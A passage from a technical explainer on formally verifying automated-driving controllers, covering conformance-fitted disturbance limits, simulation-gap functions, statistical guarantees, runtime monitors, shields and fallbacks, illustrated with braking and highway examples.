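| 6, 5% downhill | 2.85 | −0.15 | −0.15 to 0.44 |

After five runs, the model allows any deceleration from 3.12 to 3.44 m/s² for this command. The sixth measurement falls outside this range, so the lower limit drops to −0.15.

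The limits can be asymmetric about zero. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) centres them on the midpoint of the smallest range containing all the one-step prediction errors. After five runs, this gives 0.28 ± 0.16 m/s². Limits centred on zero would have to be ±0.44 m/s², almost three times as wide, and would allow for a loss of braking that no run had produced.

The sixth run changes the safety proof more than the others do. Before it, the worst case was w = 0.12, which still helps the ego car brake and adds about 2 m to the safety margin over five seconds. With w = −0.15, the margin shrinks by about 2.5 m. An engineer who tested only on level ground would have missed this. The runs provide no evidence about the lead car, which needs its own limits.

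### Tests on a real car and a real brake

Lützow and Althoff applied the method to EDGAR, an automated research car. They fitted the limits to 84 recorded runs of six time steps each. The fitted model allows a disturbance of ±0.06 m/s² in the acceleration, an error of ±0.79 m/s in the speed readings, and errors of up to 2.8 m in the position readings.

They then tested the model on 304 other runs of ten steps each, and 98.9% of the measurements were inside the reachable sets. Enlarging the limits by 20% raised this to 99.2%, but they had to triple the limits to include every measurement, which they attribute to a few outliers. When they also fitted the car's dimensions, only 93.6% of the new measurements were inside, so fitting the extra parameters made the model worse at predicting new runs.

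Having 98.9% of measurements inside the set would be excellent for an ordinary prediction, but the proof's added premise is false if even one genuine measurement falls outside it. Removing outliers is risky because an outlier may be the emergency the proof was meant to cover.

The limit of ±0.06 m/s² is slightly larger than the benchmark's friction term (0.045 m/s²) and far below the 0.35 m/s² of drag on an ordinary car. The limit may be this small because the model receives the car's acceleration as an input, and that value already includes drag if it was measured.

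The short runs are another reason for caution, because a run much shorter than the period the proof covers can make a large disturbance look like sensor noise. In one second, an acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² changes the speed by only 0.5 m/s, which is well within the allowance for bad speed readings. Over five seconds, the same error changes the speed by 2.5 m/s and the position by over 6 m.

Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that measurements can confirm conformance only for the recorded runs. Lützow and colleagues later derived a statistical guarantee for new ones. If the engineer fits p numbers to n runs, the expected probability that a new run stays inside the reachable sets throughout is at least

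1 − p/(n + 1)

With two fitted numbers, such as the upper and lower limits on w, six runs guarantee 71%, 99 runs guarantee 98%, and reaching 99.9% takes 1,999 runs. The guarantee also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it could equally well have been one of them. A winter drive isn't exchangeable with summer test runs, however many there are.

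The same paper reports bench tests of a real car brake. Eight runs simulated braking from 100 km/h with dry, wet or previously corroded surfaces. A single exact model fitted to six of the runs had two to eight times the mean squared torque error of models fitted to individual runs. A model with disturbance limits, fitted to the same six runs, enclosed all the measurements from the other two.

That was a fairly easy test, because the two remaining runs were both dry and the fitted ones included the wet and corroded brakes. All eight runs used the same brake pressure, so they provide no evidence about gentler or harder braking. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would need considerably more runs with varied commands.

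Their main theoretical result is that if separate models conform to the brakes, the engine and the other parts of a car, a model that connects them conforms to the whole car, even when the connections form feedback loops. A manufacturer could therefore measure a new brake on a bench and combine the result with existing models, although the combined limits are usually wider than limits fitted to the complete car.

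If the manufacturer changes the brake pads, an engineer can use judgment to enlarge the old limits and repeat the safety proof immediately, but there is no statistical guarantee until new measurements are available.

### Simulation-gap functions

A single limit on w will be too wide for some conditions because model errors depend on what the car is doing. In the braking example, drag and rolling resistance account for about 0.34 m/s² at 25 m/s. At 40 m/s they would account for about 0.72 m/s², which is outside the measured range. A limit wide enough for 40 m/s would be wider than necessary in a traffic jam.

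A simulation-gap function γ gives a separate limit for each state x and command u:

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

Here f is the simple model's prediction for the next time step, and f̂ is where a more realistic system ends up from the same state with the same command. An engineer can then design a controller for the simple model with a disturbance of up to γ.

We calculate that friction changes the benchmark car's acceleration by about 0.0082 m/s² during one 0.1 s control period at 30 m/s, but by only 0.0036 m/s² at 20 m/s.

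An engineer can measure the gap on a real system at only a finite number of states. To cover the states in between, the method also needs a limit on how fast the gap can change. Suppose the engineer measures a gap of 0.0082 at 30 m/s and knows it changes by at most 0.00056 for each 1 m/s. Then the gap can't exceed about 0.0088 anywhere between 29 and 31 m/s. With enough measurements, such intervals cover every speed.

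In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) represent γ with a neural network, so nobody has to guess its form in advance. They train it to lie above the measured gap at every sample and then add an allowance for the states between samples. The allowance depends on the spacing of the samples and on how steep the gap and the network can be.

The first test used a small simulated robot with Mecanum wheels, which let it move in any direction. In the simple model, the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity. The robotics simulator Gazebo served as the realistic system. In Gazebo, a controller designed without the gap function drove the robot into an obstacle, while one designed with the function reached the target. In the second test, a controller had to keep a pendulum within a range of angles in the simulator PyBullet, and it succeeded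 only with the gap function.

The guarantee is very loose. At the samples, the fitted gap along one axis is at most 0.11 m per 0.3 s step. From the paper's figures, the allowance for unseen states adds about 0.20 m, for a total of 0.31 m. The robot moves at most 0.30 m along that axis per step. A controller that allowed for the full 0.31 m couldn't guarantee any progress along that axis, so the successful design may have used a smaller allowance.

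Most of the allowance (0.17 m) comes from the steepness permitted for the gap network, which Sangeerth and Jagtap set to 10. A flatter network would reduce the allowance, if it could still fit the data. Denser sampling would also help, but halving the spacing in all four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, takes 16 times as many samples.

### Random variation and probabilistic guarantees

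A gap function with a single value for each state assumes that the robot always responds the same way. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested an earlier controller that relied on this assumption. They ran it 1,000 times in Gazebo from the same starting point, with random variation in the simulated robot, and it hit an obstacle in 44 runs.

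For the new version, the researchers repeated each sample 1,000 times and compared the model with the average result. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and the paper gives a guarantee of 95.95%.

The guarantee covers the expected trajectory, which is the average over all possible runs, so it doesn't mean that at least 95.95% of runs are safe. If half the runs pass 50 cm to the left of the planned path and half pass 50 cm to the right, the average follows the path exactly, even if the runs on the left hit an obstacle. Sangeerth and colleagues leave guarantees for individual runs to future work.

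The bound is even looser than in 2025. The reported gap is 0.112 m per 0.01 s step, during which the robot moves at most 0.01 m. The formula seems to give about 0.02 m with the listed values, but that is still twice the robot's largest movement. The 1,000 runs without a collision are good evidence that the new controller works better in this simulator, but they don't show that the bound is useful.

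*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) describes a method for measuring the gap between simulation and real hardware. The method finds an upper bound on the gap that holds with at least a chosen probability. The bound is added to the model as a disturbance, and the controller is then designed and verified in simulation. Hardware tests are needed only to measure the gap. The method was tried on the Robotarium, a robotics test platform, and on a four-legged robot.

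If an engineer draws 300 independent random samples and uses the largest gap among them as the limit, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future samples will exceed it. Lowering that to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. This method doesn't require a bound on the rate of change, but the gap may exceed the limit in the remaining cases, and those may be concentrated in one dangerous situation, such as hard braking.

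### Whether the assumptions hold on a road

Sangeerth and Jagtap's guarantee covers every state only if the limits on the rate of change are correct, and they estimate these limits from data. If the gap rises steeply between two samples, the estimate can be too low. Some effects have no useful limit. For example, a car that moves half a metre from dry road onto ice may lose most of its grip.

The samples also have to represent the places where the car will drive. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that the gap measured for a walking robot was repeatable and could be used to tell environments apart. This suggests that the measurement is reliable, but also that a gap measured in one environment may be wrong in another.

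The two simulation-gap papers have a more basic weakness, because both measured the difference between a simple model and a simulator. To cover a real robot, an engineer would have to add the difference between the simulator and the robot:

gap to the robot ≤ gap to the simulator + simulator's own error

Neither paper measures the last term. Detailed simulators can be wrong in ways that matter, as the false crashes in highway-env showed. Akella et al. and Lützow and Althoff avoid this problem by measuring real machines, although they can collect far fewer samples that way. It would make sense to use the simulator to find where the gap is large and run the limited hardware tests there.

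### Runtime monitors

Tests before release can't cover every road, so a car can also check the model's assumptions as it drives. A runtime monitor checks whether each command and the car's motion fit the proved model. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives the conditions for this check from the model, so programmers don't have to guess them.

For the controller, the result is the same kind of formula that VerSAILLE uses to check a network in advance. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a car at position p that must stay above zero. Its controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. With a plus sign marking the new values, the formula for the controller is

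p⁺ = p,  p + Tv⁺ > 0,  t⁺ = 0

The decision itself must not change the car's position, the new velocity must keep that position above zero until the next decision, and the clock t must restart. If the car is at 2 m and T is 0.1 s, a velocity of −15 m/s passes because the car would still be at 0.5 m after that time, while −25 m/s fails because the car would be at −0.5 m.

This is a controller monitor. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works for a network of any size, and evaluating the formula takes very little computation.

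A model monitor checks whether the measured motion fits the equations. Suppose a proof ignores the lag and assumes that full braking decelerates the car at 4 to 5 m/s². A car that brakes fully from 30 m/s must then be travelling at 29.5 to 29.6 m/s after 0.1 s. If it is travelling at 29.7 m/s, the model doesn't describe this car on this road, and the proof no longer applies.

Even a speed sensor error of 0.1 m/s could cause a false alarm or hide a real problem here. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors can't observe every quantity. The model also needs some slack, because no real car would pass a monitor that required exact agreement with the benchmark's equations.

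A computer may also evaluate the formula inexactly, because the formula uses exact real numbers and computers round. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, which turns the monitors into verified executable code. The code replaces unsafe commands and reports when the plant departs from the model.

### Fallbacks and shields

A controller monitor rejects a command before it reaches the brakes and engine, so the software can discard it and send one from a fallback controller instead.

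A model monitor can raise an alarm only after the car has moved differently enough from the model for the sensors to detect it. By then, the car may have left the states from which the fallback is safe. *Verified Runtime Validation* explains that a fallback can recover from a violation with no permanent physical effect, but for an error in the motion, it would have had to start acting when the deviation began. A designer therefore has to reserve some distance to cover the time it takes to detect a problem.

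In the highway model, the fallback for a car following another is to brake at a guaranteed minimum rate or harder. The proof assumes the car can brake this hard. If the minimum is 4 m/s² but the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s², the car needs twice the distance to stop and may hit the car ahead, even though the monitor, the network and the software all work as intended.

A shield intervenes more gently than a fallback. Many networks produce a probability for each possible action. Suppose a network assigns 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 10% to braking. If accelerating is unsafe but holding speed is safe, a monitor with a braking fallback brakes the car, while a shield holds the car's speed.

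Fulton and Platzer developed a shield of this kind, called justified speculative control, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* and *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It restricts the network only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and otherwise lets the network choose freely. This freedom is reasonable during training in a simulator, since the proof is no longer a reason to prefer one action over another and the network may learn something useful. On a public road, most engineers would probably want the car to slow down instead.

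### Results on the simulated highway

Prebet and colleagues tested both methods on the first of their two highway networks, with 1,000 runs for each combination:

| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual front car: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usual front car: average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Braking front car: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking front car: average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

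Both methods prevented every crash without changing the network. The monitor reduced the reward by about 5% in ordinary traffic, because it sometimes replaced an action that would have been dangerous only if the front car had braked hard. The shield did not measurably reduce the reward. It held the car's speed in 6.3% of the time steps, which the monitored network never did.

This is strong evidence for the controller monitor, but the experiment hardly tested the model monitor. The simulator deviated from the proved model so often that a full check would have switched off the shield in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the cars were in a state where the fallback was safe. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that check because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

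The shield would have been inactive most of the time with the full check. It worked with the reduced check, but the monitor could then miss movements that the proof doesn't allow. The same choice would arise with a real car and an overly precise model. Disturbance limits from conformance tests could help by defining how much deviation the monitor should treat as normal.

### Whether a monitor would notice the friction term

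A car's sensors would probably not detect the benchmark's friction term during an emergency. At 30 m/s, the term changes the speed by about 0.0045 m/s in each control period and by 0.20 m/s over five seconds. The error limit fitted to EDGAR's speed readings was ±0.79 m/s. If both the first and the last reading could be wrong by that much, it would take about 35 seconds to be certain of a discrepancy.

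EDGAR's limits describe the worst readings, and averaging many readings would shorten this time. But then the monitor would have to distinguish drag from a 0.5% slope, which has almost the same effect. An accelerometer has a similar problem, because tilting it by about a quarter of a degree changes its reading by 0.045 m/s².

Missing this discrepancy would do no direct harm, since the friction term slightly increases the safety margin. The discrepancy would also fall within any realistic disturbance limit, so a sensible model monitor shouldn't raise an alarm. If friction did cause the 2020 violations, it did so by making the network brake less. A controller monitor is the right tool for catching that, because it checks the network's command regardless of what caused it.

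However, the monitor would need an envelope that enforces the safe-distance rule, and Vakili and colleagues proved only that theirs prevents collisions. Suppose the cars begin from the hardest start in the top speed band, both can brake at 5 m/s², and the network does nothing when the lead car brakes. After about 1.6 seconds, the gap falls below the 52.7 m that the safe-distance rule requires. At that moment, the collision envelope would require full braking only if the gap were about 44 m or less. A car with this monitor could therefore avoid every crash and still be UNSAFE in the 2020 sense.

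### Whether an alarm about tyre grip would come in time

Poor grip is much easier to detect than air drag, but the alarm may come too late to help. Suppose the ego car starts from the same state and the network commands 3.2 m/s² of braking, just enough to satisfy the safe-distance rule on a dry road. But the ego car is on a wet stretch where its tyres can deliver only 2 m/s², while the lead car is still on dry road and brakes at 5 m/s².

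Because of the lag, the tyres don't reach their limit until about half a second after the command. Until then, the car moves exactly as the model predicts. If the monitor allows a disturbance of 0.27 m/s² and measures acceleration perfectly, it can raise the alarm after about 0.6 s. With only EDGAR's speed readings, it might need almost 3 s.

Even the earlier alarm helps little, because the fallback is to brake harder and the tyres are already at their grip limit. After five seconds the gap is about 16 m shorter than the rule requires, and if the wet stretch continues, the ego car hits the lead car. To avoid the collision by braking alone, the ego car would have needed a gap of about 140 m when the lead driver braked, but it had only 59 m.

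The car therefore has to allow for poor grip before it needs to brake hard. In this model, a monitor that only compares predicted and measured motion can't detect poor grip that early, because the car moves the same way on wet and dry roads when driven gently. The car would need other evidence, such as rain, a temperature near freezing or a report from a vehicle ahead, and would then have to slow down and leave a longer gap.
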